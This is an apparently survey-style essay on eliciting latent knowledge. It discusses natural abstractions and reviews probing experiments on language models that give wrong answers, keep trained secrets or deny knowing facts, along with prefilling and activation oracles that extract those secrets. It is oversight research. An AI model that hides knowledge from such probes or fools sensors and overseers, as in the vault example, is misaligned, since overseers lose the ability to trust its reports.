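Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that training will select it. ARC did not take even existence for granted. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what a translation should do or why one should exist. Their intuition is that both models make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so a translator should go from the predictor's model to reality and from there to the human's model. The theorem makes part of that intuition precise, but it applies equally to concepts the owner does not want the reporter to use.

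The owner's belief that the diamond is safe affects what the owner says, whether the owner calls the police, and what the owner tells the insurer. Each of these is good evidence of the belief, and the belief largely explains why they are correlated. The belief is therefore roughly a natural latent over these observations, much as temperature is over two parts of a gas. It is also an ordinary human concept. The predictor and the owner could share both this concept and the concept of the diamond's location, and the two concepts give the same answer whenever nobody is fooled.

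Whether a predictor learns about human beliefs depends on its training data. A predictor that has to predict how guards will react needs at least a rough model of what they believe, while one trained on footage of an empty vault would gain little from such a model. A language model learns from text that people wrote, which records their beliefs more directly than it records the facts. Christiano and colleagues expected a reporter to reuse the predictor's model of people if developers trained the two together. They set this case aside because a reporter could also model people on its own, a case they considered harder.

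If the predictor shares our concepts, however, the reused model becomes the bigger danger. Reading a variable for the owner's belief is about as simple as reading one for the diamond, since each takes about 40 bits to specify in the earlier calculation. Simulating a person from scratch is much more complicated.

The choice is still much easier than it would be without shared concepts, when an astronomical number of readings may fit the labels. With two candidates, one reliable example where they differ is enough to choose between them, such as an old theft that fooled everyone at first and was discovered later. But "what somebody will eventually find out" also fits such examples, and it gives the wrong answer about thefts that nobody discovers. People can label only the cases that somebody found out about, so this third candidate is harder to rule out with labels.

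Looking at how the variables relate to one another may work better. Christiano and colleagues suggested that if researchers looking for a neuron that represents the diamond instead found one that represents people thinking there is a diamond, its connections to other neurons might reveal the mistake. Hacking the camera should change the variable for belief but not the variable for the diamond.

Simply matching the structure of the two models, as de Blanc did, does not solve this. Christiano and colleagues point out that if someone has tampered with the sensors so that an empty vault looks normal, the best-matching map translates it as a normal vault. The human model expects a normal vault to look exactly like this. Translating it as "an empty vault with hacked sensors" might match less well, because people are less accurate at predicting what hacked sensors will show.

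In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes writing verified facts in the training data in a different syntax from claims that people made, so that users could ask what the AI believes instead of what a person would say. He argues that people could trust such a system when it expressed high confidence, although it might withhold some of what it knew, and he does not claim to have fully solved the problem. The separate syntax would encourage the AI to distinguish facts from beliefs. But people can mark only the facts they have verified, so the marked examples would fit both "true" and "what people can verify".

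### When the predictor knows more than the owner

The theorem also requires the owner and the predictor to make the same predictions, but they don't in the cases the owner cares about. Suppose a plan hacks the camera and removes the diamond. The owner sees a diamond on the screen and is 99% sure that a visitor would find one in the vault, while the predictor expects the visitor to find an empty pedestal. According to *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, how far an AI's abstractions converge with ours probably depends heavily on how closely its data and knowledge match ours.

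One reply is that the owner can choose familiar observables, such as the views from two cameras. The owner and the predictor might agree about what the cameras will show during ordinary operation. Either view shows whether the diamond is there, so the owner's concept could be a natural latent over the two views. By the theorem, the owner's concept would then be a function of the predictor's latent, if that latent accounts for all the connections between the views.

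But the guarantee covers only the agreed cases, and only on average. Suppose one in a million of those cases involves tampering, and the predictor's state shows which ones. Even if the translation gave no information about the diamond in the tampering cases, this would add at most a millionth of a bit to the average uncertainty. The theorem's bound could therefore be tiny even if the translation were useless for detecting theft, and the search procedure would favour exactly the plans on which the translation failed.

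Tampering can also stop the diamond's presence from being a natural latent. Redundancy fails because a hacked camera provides no information about the diamond. More generally, a latent that can be worked out from the video has the same value whenever the video is the same, so it can't distinguish a safe diamond from a perfect fake. The owner could choose other observables, such as the weight on the pedestal or a visitor's report. But a sophisticated enough plan might defeat those too, and a predictor trained only on the camera's video may not predict them.

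The reply works better if we also assume that the predictor uses the same variable for the diamond in ordinary and tampered situations. A translation that the owner finds in ordinary cases would then carry over to tampered ones. The assumption is plausible, because diamonds obey the same physics whether or not the camera works, and keeping one record of where things are is simpler than keeping two. But the theorem doesn't imply it, and the Messi example shows how it could be false.

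## Whether natural abstractions depend on the observer's scale, interests and data

A predictor is likely to share the owner's concept of a diamond only if such concepts come mainly from the world and not from the mind that uses them. Wentworth's clearest example is a gas in a closed box. In *The Plan*, a 2025 update on his research, he claims that the gas's energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything anyone could use to predict its motion after a fairly short time, whether they are a human, a superintelligence or an alien.

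### How chaos erases the details

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explained the mechanism using hard balls that bounce around a table without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. A starting error of one nanometre grows to about a metre after thirty or so collisions, and the observer can then no longer say where on the table the ball is. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten collisions. Only conserved quantities such as the total energy stay predictable.

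The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that in a deterministic world two different starting states always lead to two different later states, so no information is lost. Wentworth replied that information is lost between the system and the observer. A ruler gives the same reading if a ball is moved a nanometre to the side, and a person contains far too few atoms to record the state of everything else.

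The argument therefore assumes an observer whose measurements have limited precision, which is a mild assumption because it applies to any physical mind. The claim also depends on how far ahead the observer is predicting. Over a time too short for molecules to collide, their individual velocities are the best guide to where they will be. In an ordinary tank, today's energy is useless for predicting the gas's state next year, because by then the gas will have reached room temperature. Wentworth's three variables are the right summary between these extremes, on the timescales humans happen to care about.

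### Descriptions that hold at one scale

A critic trained in theoretical physics disputes the gas example, arguing that nobody can derive the summary of a gas from the behaviour of its molecules without making choices that the physics leaves open. One is the choice of coarse-graining, which treats slightly different arrangements of molecules as the same. The entropy of a gas measures how many arrangements fit its overall description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists have to divide them into cells before they can count arrangements, and the classical laws of motion do not fix the size of the cells. Entropy calculated without cells never changes, and only the coarse-grained version rises as the gas mixes. The critic concludes that another observer could choose a different coarse-graining and end up with different summaries.

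This objection is stronger against entropy than against Wentworth's three variables (energy, volume and particle number), which don't need cells. Even for entropy, if the number of molecules is fixed, halving the size of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of every state, so it doesn't change which states have more entropy.

The physicist also points out that the laws of motion work equally well backwards, so explaining why entropy rises towards the future also requires assuming that the universe began with very low entropy. The usual derivation treats molecules as if they did not interact, which fails for liquids and solids even though thermodynamics applies to them. And temperature corresponds to average kinetic energy in a gas of molecules, but to something else in a box of radiation. A translator would therefore need a different microscopic formula for "temperature" in each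 kind of system. That is a practical difficulty, but none of this implies that two observers of the same box would summarise it differently. In a box of radiation, the walls absorb and emit light, so the number of photons isn't conserved. Energy and volume are therefore enough to summarise the box, and an alien would need the same two variables.

The physicist's broader argument is that physics is a patchwork of theories, each accurate at its own scale, that do not fit together smoothly. For example, sunlight passing through rippled water makes bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness at those lines, whereas wave theory predicts finite brightness and fine fringes, which become too narrow to see as the wavelength shrinks but do not fade away. Physicists use waves to describe the fringes and rays to describe the shape that the fringes follow. Similarly,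 before physicists could state precisely how general relativity approaches Newton's theory of gravity, they had to rewrite Newton's theory in a geometrical form that he never used. The physicist infers that minds that learned at different scales might have different concepts, and that more data might not merge them.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires two agents to make the same predictions about some chosen observables, and each agent's latent variable to explain every link between those observables. It does not require one theory to follow smoothly from another. Newton's and Einstein's theories agree closely about most of the solar system, but the guarantee weakens where their predictions differ. A model that works at the scale of electrons might share few observables with people, and then the theorem would have little to apply to.

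Leo Gao's point that a mind with unlimited computing power would simulate every air molecule also concerns scale. He gives the simpler example of a coin toss, which people call fifty-fifty because they can't calculate the result. A mind that could model the air currents and the coin's spin would predict the result and have no use for the odds. Defenders of the hypothesis accept that reasoning at the lower level is correct, but they argue that it takes far more computation, and that any correct reasoning that takes little computation has to use natural abstractions.

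How much a reasoner can predict with little effort depends on its resources, but more so in some systems than in others. In the gas, predicting each further collision requires doubling the precision again, so even enormous resources extend the forecast only slightly. A coin turns over a limited number of times before it lands, so moderately better measurement could make the fifty-fifty summary unnecessary. Human concepts that summarise something chaotic should therefore remain useful to much more capable models, while concepts that only reflect what people find hard to calculate may not.

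### Concepts that serve a purpose

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. He says they need similar senses, since a system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, and similar environments, since someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. They also need similar goals, and similar pressures and limits.

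Harwood illustrates the last two with a game on a six-by-six board whose squares are black or white. A player moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. After a million steps, the player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. A program could play perfectly by storing a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, without any concept of halves. If training penalised long programs, the resulting program would probably group the squares into top and bottom halves.

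Suppose a second player is identical except that it scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the inner four-by-four block. Harwood expects it to form concepts of the rim and the middle, and not of the halves. The two pairs of concepts are statistically independent. The rim has 20 squares, 10 in each half, so learning that a square is in the top half leaves the chance that it is on the rim at 20 in 36. Anyone translating between the players would have to use the position of each square.

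The most detailed reply to Harwood accepted only one of his conditions, that the systems must share most of their environment. Their senses can differ, since people can't see infrared light or radio waves but developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Their goals and pressures can differ too, and one standard way to refute the hypothesis would be to show that systems with different goals or pressures don't converge on the same abstractions. However, the goals must reward fairly general abilities, and the system must acquire them. A narrower system will use only some of the natural abstractions, but the hypothesis still predicts that it will draw on a discrete list rather than a continuous range of possible concepts.

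On this account, neither player of the board game is a counterexample, because flipping squares requires no general ability. Another commenter added that if both played on the same board, the first would have to learn about the rim and the middle to predict what the second would do. These are reasonable answers, but they make the hypothesis harder to test. A defender could attribute any failure to converge to a lack of generality, unless researchers can measure generality independently. Harwood asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis, since examples of systems that hadn't converged did not seem to count.

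Wentworth gave a reason to expect general systems to learn many concepts they don't immediately need. In a game that reveals its winning condition only near the end, a good player first gathers resources and information that would help with almost any condition. An agent that learns its goal late similarly benefits from knowing the broadly useful features of its environment. He also answered the objection that pressure is useless to someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be. He argued that chaos prevents that person from predicting the molecule's position better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, so those variables remain the best summary. If the person cares only about a detail that nobody can predict, no summary will help. He agreed, though, that what counts as a natural summary depends on what the observer can observe.

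Many everyday categories depend more obviously on people's interests. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a dandelion can be a weed on a lawn and a crop in a field of salad leaves. The philosopher John Dupré defends a general view of this kind, which he calls promiscuous realism. He holds that living things have many real similarities, and that the right way to classify them depends on the purpose.

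In the AXRP interview, Wentworth says that someone studying the shape of a whale's body will learn more by grouping it with fish, while someone studying its metabolism or genes will learn more by grouping it with mammals. He considers both groupings natural and compatible. Biologists prefer "mammal" because it helps with a much wider variety of questions. On this view, an observer's interests determine which of the existing categories they use.

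That account fits whales better than weeds, because nothing about a dandelion makes it a weed. But the concept does summarise what gardeners do. Anyone who sees them pull up one kind of plant can guess that they will also spray it and complain about it. A model that learned from gardeners would probably acquire the concept, but one that learned only from plant genomes would not. "Justice" may be similar, since it seems to depend partly on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. In the vault, "the diamond has moved" describes a physical fact, whereas "the diamond has been stolen" also depends on who owns it.

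Harwood's other example is the honeybee, which has a concept of the dance that tells other bees where to find flowers. People don't share this concept by default, and they needed years of study to understand the dance. Defenders of the hypothesis might take this success as evidence for it, but Harwood answers that people converged on the bees' concept only because they set out to understand bees, which hardly counts as natural convergence. Whether the convergence is natural matters less for translation, because anyone trying to read a model's knowledge has already set out to understand its concepts. The important question is how much effort this would take.

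Harwood also reports a suggestion by the researcher Alex Altair that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that large changes in its abstractions might require exponentially different goals. Proving such a result would give "natural" a measurable meaning between "shared by every mind" and "shared by identical minds". Harwood had not found any work that proved one.

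### Dependence on data

The coin example from Wentworth and Lorell can show how much depends on the data an observer has. With batches of 1,000 flips, one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. Now suppose each batch is a single flip, so that its median is just the result of that flip. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then once one flip has landed heads, the chance that the next will land heads is 2/3. The remaining uncertainty is

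−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

out of a possible one bit. The theorem's bound is then 2 × 0.918, or about 1.84 bits, which is more than the median contains and so guarantees nothing. With batches of 100 flips the uncertainty is about 0.18 bits.

The median of one flip and the median of 1,000 flips are different quantities, but the result is much the same for one fixed fact, such as whether the coin favours heads. An observer has about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about this after one flip and about 0.04 bits after 1,000. The fact is therefore close to redundant for an observer who sees the coin in long runs, but far from redundant for one who compares only single flips. An observer who sees one flip at a time but remembers them all can group them into batches, so memory matters as well as the senses.

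Wentworth and Lorell introduce their theorem by noting that neural networks seem to converge on concepts similar to each other's and to people's, which they take as a sign that convergence is the usual outcome. The physicist accepts that current networks converge but attributes this to their training data and a shared preference for simple, smooth solutions. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, and language models learn from what people chose to write. Both sources are full of the objects, actions and relationships that people care about, so a model of images and a model of text will both learn something like "car".

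On this account, even the instruments that collect the data reflect human perception and theory. Cameras record the narrow band of light that human eyes can see, at frame rates suited to human vision, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly to find the Higgs boson, which their theory had already predicted, and they used the theory to decide where to look. The physicist concludes that today's models are approaching the statistics of the human-scale world as people have recorded it. A model trained only on quantum simulations, cosmological data or protein folding might learn quite different concepts.

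One reply is that today's datasets are too narrow, and that a capable enough system trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together would arrive at one set of concepts. The physicist answers that such a collection would still contain only what people chose to measure, and that theories from different scales may not fit together.

The human selection of training data is a serious alternative explanation of the agreement between current models, because natural abstractions and shared human data would both lead to it. But choosing what to record doesn't create the patterns in the recording, just as choosing to photograph a chair doesn't make its legs move with its seat. Human choices could easily leave a model without some concepts and determine which categories are useful to it. It is harder to see how they could create a concept like "solid object".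 It is also still a conjecture that other data would lead to different concepts, and testing it would require models trained on something other than human records.

If the physicist is right, developers can still expect to find human concepts in models trained on human data. But that expectation would depend on how companies currently train models, which could change.

### Relative to observables or relative to a mind

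Some of this disagreement comes from conflating the claim that a natural latent depends on the choice of observables with the claim that it depends on the observer's mind. Wentworth and Lorell concede the first claim, since their theorem covers only agents who divide their observations in the same way. The coin example shows how much that division matters. Once the division and the probabilities are fixed, anyone can check mediation and redundancy without knowing either agent's goals, senses or internal design. In that sense, the theorem doesn't support the second claim.

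A real mind's senses and interests influence which observables it attends to, and its knowledge determines the probabilities it assigns to them. For an observer who doesn't know the temperature of a gas, the temperature is the natural latent over separate chunks of the gas. Once an observer has measured the temperature exactly, the chunks give almost no further information about each other, so no informative natural latent is left. The two observers would have no trouble understanding each other, but their models satisfy the theorem's conditions with different latents.

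Defenders reply that physics limits the choice of observables. Objects affect only what is near them, and senses deliver information about one neighbourhood at a time, so no evolving creature would treat a mixture of five distant places as a single thing. This is a good reason to expect different minds to divide the world by location, but it doesn't determine how large each region is or how long each observation lasts. In the coin example, the flips were separate events in both calculations, and only the batch size changed.

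### Models that learn from other sources

A predictor trained on ordinary security footage would have much the same data as its owner. A predictor trained on radar or vibration sensors would have different data, but those sensors still record solid bodies that move as a unit, so it could plausibly form a concept of the diamond as an object. It would have less reason to form the concepts of ownership and permission that distinguish a theft from a delivery. The owner could start the translation with observables that they both predict well, such as whether a door is open.

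Developers of a simulation choose the observables when they decide what to record. If they save a simulated fluid once a second on a coarse grid, the data may show large, slow currents but no small eddies. Researchers could save the same simulation at several resolutions and check which of a model's concepts appear at every resolution. Those would be better candidates for shared concepts than ones tied to a particular grid.

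Fluids also test a version of the hypothesis that John Wentworth and David Lorell discuss in *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*. This version holds that human minds already use every basic type of concept that is natural in our world, the types that people express with nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases. People may lack a word for a particular concept, but they would never need a new type. For instance, an eddy should be recognisable as an object with a shape and a path. If fluid flow had a natural kind of structure that fitted none of these types, this version would be false.

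Wentworth thinks people probably have the right types of concept, because evolution would have favoured minds that could use whatever types their world made natural. This argument is most convincing for the conditions in which people evolved. It gives less reason to expect that people have the right types of concept for electrons or the insides of proteins. Wentworth also allows that new types might become natural if people or AI systems changed the environment enough.

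A model that learns mainly from its own experience could differ from people on all four of Harwood's conditions at once. Its goals would influence its concepts most while it was still narrow, when the defenders' reply doesn't imply convergence. Its goals might come to involve a molecular pattern that no human has noticed, and its other concepts might reorganise around that pattern. Developers could inspect the model's concepts for such changes throughout training, but if the concepts were very sensitive to goals, they would have to do so impractically often.

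Wentworth answers that people could understand even a concept like that once they paid attention to it, because a general intelligence can pick up almost any natural abstraction when it needs to. The honeybee's dance suggests that this can take years, and a model in training may change much faster.

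## Experiments on reading a model's knowledge when its answers are wrong

In the vault problem, even if a model shares a concept with people, training may pick out a different one that fits the same examples. Large language models are useful for testing whether this happens because they learn mainly from human text and so probably share most of the concepts people would ask them about. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to questions they already know the answers to, then check whether they can recover the right answers from its activations.

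### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's representation of truth without labelling any statement as true or false. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both versions. The method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups. It then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising

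[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second pushes one of them towards zero, which stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to get the models to give wrong answers too. This did not work on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without these questions and 83.8% with them.

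Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the method's objective does not single out truth. Any rule can be used to sort the questions into two groups, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. If p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other, both terms of the objective are zero. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions, and all 2⁶⁰⁰ ways of answering them score perfectly. The proof doesn't show which of these a linear probe can express or which one training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

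In one experiment, the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of probes meant to separate positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Many had learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some perfectly. The probes that did this differed from the others only in their random starting values.

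Another experiment came closer to the human simulator. The prompt described Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and stated her opinion, which Farquhar and colleagues had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This prompt heavily emphasized her opinion, and the researchers had to repeat it several times to get an equally clear result with a model trained to follow instructions. A subtler version described Alice's general attitude but not her view of any particular item, and almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on the questions her attitude affected.

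*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempts a fix and traces the problem to an unstated assumption. Contrast-consistent search removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question and relies on the next most prominent one being truth. That may hold for plain questions, but when a prompt contains somebody's opinion, the opinion may be more prominent than the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected that more sophisticated methods would also have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

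### Models that err when a name appears

A few reliable labels could supply what contrast-consistent search lacks, and the vault's owner has labels for easy cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested how far such labels go. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. If the prompt contains the name Alice, a quirky model answers correctly. If it contains the name Bob, the model makes a systematic mistake. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. (This Alice and Bob have no connection with the agents in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem.)

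Mallen and colleagues ranked the questions by difficulty, trained linear probes on the easiest quarter with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. Because Alice's answers are right, two readings fit the training examples, as in the vault. A probe could learn to predict the right answer or the answer the model is about to give, and these differ when Bob is in the prompt.

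Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53 at identifying the truth on his hard questions. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's hard questions, which averaged 0.87. The best of the seven methods was a supervised classifier (logistic regression) that was given both the "true" and "false" versions of each question. It scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When it was trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested on Bob's, it recovered 89%.

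The missing quarter is mostly due to the probes trained on Alice's easy questions finding a direction close to the best one, but not the best one itself. A probe trained on correct labels with Bob in the prompt scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 that the same kind of probe reached with Alice. The right answer was therefore still in the activations while the model was giving the wrong one.

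The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on late layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best layer's probe on the kind of question used for training. This rule needs no labels from Bob. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when used as its inventors intended, with training on all the questions, including Bob's.

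The best method recovered 92% of the gap on film and product sentiment but 40% on science questions. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the questions for one model, Mistral 7B, the best method's recovery fell only from 87% to 83%, while contrast-consistent search's recovery fell from 67% to about zero.

An AUROC of 0.79 would encourage the vault's owner, but it would not be high enough to rely on safely. The probe ranks a false statement above a true one about one time in five, and the vault's search procedure would look for plans that the probe gets wrong. The experiments on quirky models included no such search. The models' mistakes also followed simple rules, and the prompt indicated when those rules applied.

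Mallen and colleagues also built a simple anomaly detector, which learned the usual pattern of the probes' outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But it also scored between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the probe, on a dataset about capital cities where Bob's answers barely differed from Alice's. The detector may therefore have been responding partly to the change of name.

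### Models trained to keep a secret

A quirky model gives a wrong answer without denying that it knows the right one. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints. The researchers recovered the word both by clever prompting and by examining the model's activations.

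Their larger follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), added two more kinds of model. One tailors its replies to a user of a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The other follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and refuses to reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues gave a transcript and a general description of the secret to a smaller language model, the auditor, and asked it to guess the secret. The baseline was the auditor's success with the transcript alone.

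The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 models. It did worse on Taboo, apparently because training had suppressed the English word. Asking for the word in another language helped.

Tools that examine the activations also beat the transcript alone in most settings, but by less. One was the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would be likely to output if it stopped there. Another was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kinds of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This didn't help the auditor and sometimes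 misled it, except on Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other settings, the useful clues therefore came from the model having learned the secret.

When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without computing what the secret is, so its activations don't contain it. This happened most often with Taboo. Similarly, a predictor that only has to forecast what a screen shows may never compute what is behind it.

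The activation methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the study, because Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned two of the models almost entirely on material about the secret, which left traces of it throughout their activations. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed most of the methods' advantage. Secrets that arise during ordinary training might be even harder to find, because they could be distributed more widely across a model's activations.

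### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A probe answers one question that its designer chose in advance. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a second language model, called a verbaliser, to answer any question about a target model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes the training. Researchers give the target model a prompt that assigns it a persona or goal, record its activations, and pair them with a question and answer about that persona. The verbaliser learns to produce the answer from the activations and the question. A separate commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. The verbaliser has much the same role as the reporter in the vault problem.

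A verbaliser might also work out from the activations what text the target was processing, then answer from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by giving a language model only the text and asking it for facts such as the currency of the United States. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the text-only model and LatentQA, a verbalisation method, both averaged 64%. On Ministral, a model of the same size, the text-only model averaged 68% and LatentQA 61%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answers based on that reconstruction were at least as accurate as LatentQA's on four of six kinds of question.

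These questions can't show whose knowledge the verbaliser is using, since both models have learned the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, which gave it facts the verbaliser had not been trained on. When the facts fit the associations of each person's name, LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% from the text alone. The score fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so the 72% may not reflect a successful reading of the activations. With invented names and invented facts, LatentQA scored zero on all six attributes.

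When researchers gave the verbaliser activations from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers fit the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones. It answered roughly as a person who knew only the name would, which makes this a measurable example of the human simulator.

Li and colleagues also reversed the mismatch by teaching the invented facts to the verbaliser and not to the target. A verbaliser that faithfully reported the target's knowledge would have scored zero, but LatentQA scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because the dataset used for this training had at most ten possible values per attribute.

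The verbaliser accounts for only some of the failures. On a related dataset, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on correct answers, and it reached only 18% to 38%, so a prompt containing just a name may not bring the facts strongly into the activations. The study also used only relatively small models.

### Activation oracles and concept decoders

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether broader training would make a verbaliser read more and guess less. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a row of placeholders and a question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the system takes the oracle's own activation h and adds an activation v from the target, rescaled to the same length:

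h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA's questions about personas, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle received the activations for a short run of words and had to predict the words just before or after it.

Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles to models that had been fine-tuned to hide something. An oracle is a copy of the model from before that fine-tuning, so it can't already know the secret. On the Base64 models, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that examined activations. On Taboo, it identified the secret word 21% of the time, against 4%. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracles matched or beat the best prompting method. For each kind of secret, the researchers wrote two versions of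 the question by hand and used whichever did better on separate validation prompts.

They also repeated the shuffled-biography test with their own version of the dataset. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% after full training. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it reached 35%, although the broader training made no clear difference there. The fine-tuned targets answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but dropped to near chance on yes-or-no versions, so they may not have stored the facts firmly. The oracles extract some information that only the target has, but not much.

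Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle often answers even when it has little evidence, because its training doesn't reward expressing doubt. It also gives no reasons, so a user can't trace an answer back to anything in the target model.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed the second problem by forcing all the information through a short list of concepts. An encoder converts the activation at each token (a word or part of a word) into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, without seeing the question. A decoder receives only those concepts and the question. Huang and colleagues trained the two together on web text to predict the next 16 tokens from the activations of the 16 before. They then froze the encoder, trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target model assumes about its user, using 78 attributes, and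 tested it on gender and age. With enough training, it matched a LatentQA-style decoder that could see all the activations. A version that used an ordinary sparse autoencoder as its encoder did poorly.

The benefit is that people can inspect the concepts behind an answer. For instance, when the target refused a harmful request, it usually cited the user's safety. The decoder cited legal liability instead, and concepts whose descriptions mentioned liability were active. But nobody knows the target's real reason, so this example can't show that the decoder is right. The descriptions are also unreliable because an automated system writes them. In one example where the target assumed the user was male, two of the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

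Work in 2026 has concentrated on the weaknesses of these readers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current oracles are vague, sometimes invent things, and are hard to evaluate because an oracle can do well by reconstructing the surrounding text. It proposes fixes including better conversational training data and activations from several layers at once. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) deals with fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. An oracle may be unable to describe a concept that is present in the activations, so its failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

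*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) could not reproduce LatentQA from its released code and trained model. It reported no score for the method, because a score from a failed replication would have looked like evidence that trained readers fail.

Researchers have begun to use oracles to ask about a model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or is in real use. It asks with the two options in each order, since an oracle may favour the one it read last. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model being studied, partly because earlier work found that models explain their own computations better than other models do. *MechELK* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to locate candidate knowledge, then tests whether it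 is causally relevant. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often the method finds "knowledge" that the model doesn't have.

### Facts that people already have words for

In all these studies, people could already express the hidden fact. Mallen and colleagues tried to detect whether a sum was correct. Cywiński and colleagues hid the word "gold" or a user's gender, and Li and colleagues hid an invented person's favourite food. The researchers chose the fact, wrote the labels in English and knew the right answer. This guaranteed that a correct translation existed, so the experiments test only whether a method selects it.

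The evidence that we can read a model's knowledge when its answers are wrong is fairly encouraging. A linear probe trained on easy cases where the model answers truthfully recovers most of the truth on hard cases where it doesn't, which is much better than the worst-case argument guarantees. Methods without labels do worse, and readers that answer in fluent English are the most prone to error, because they can fall back on their own extensive knowledge. This fits the counting argument that a more flexible translator can fit the same examples in more ways.

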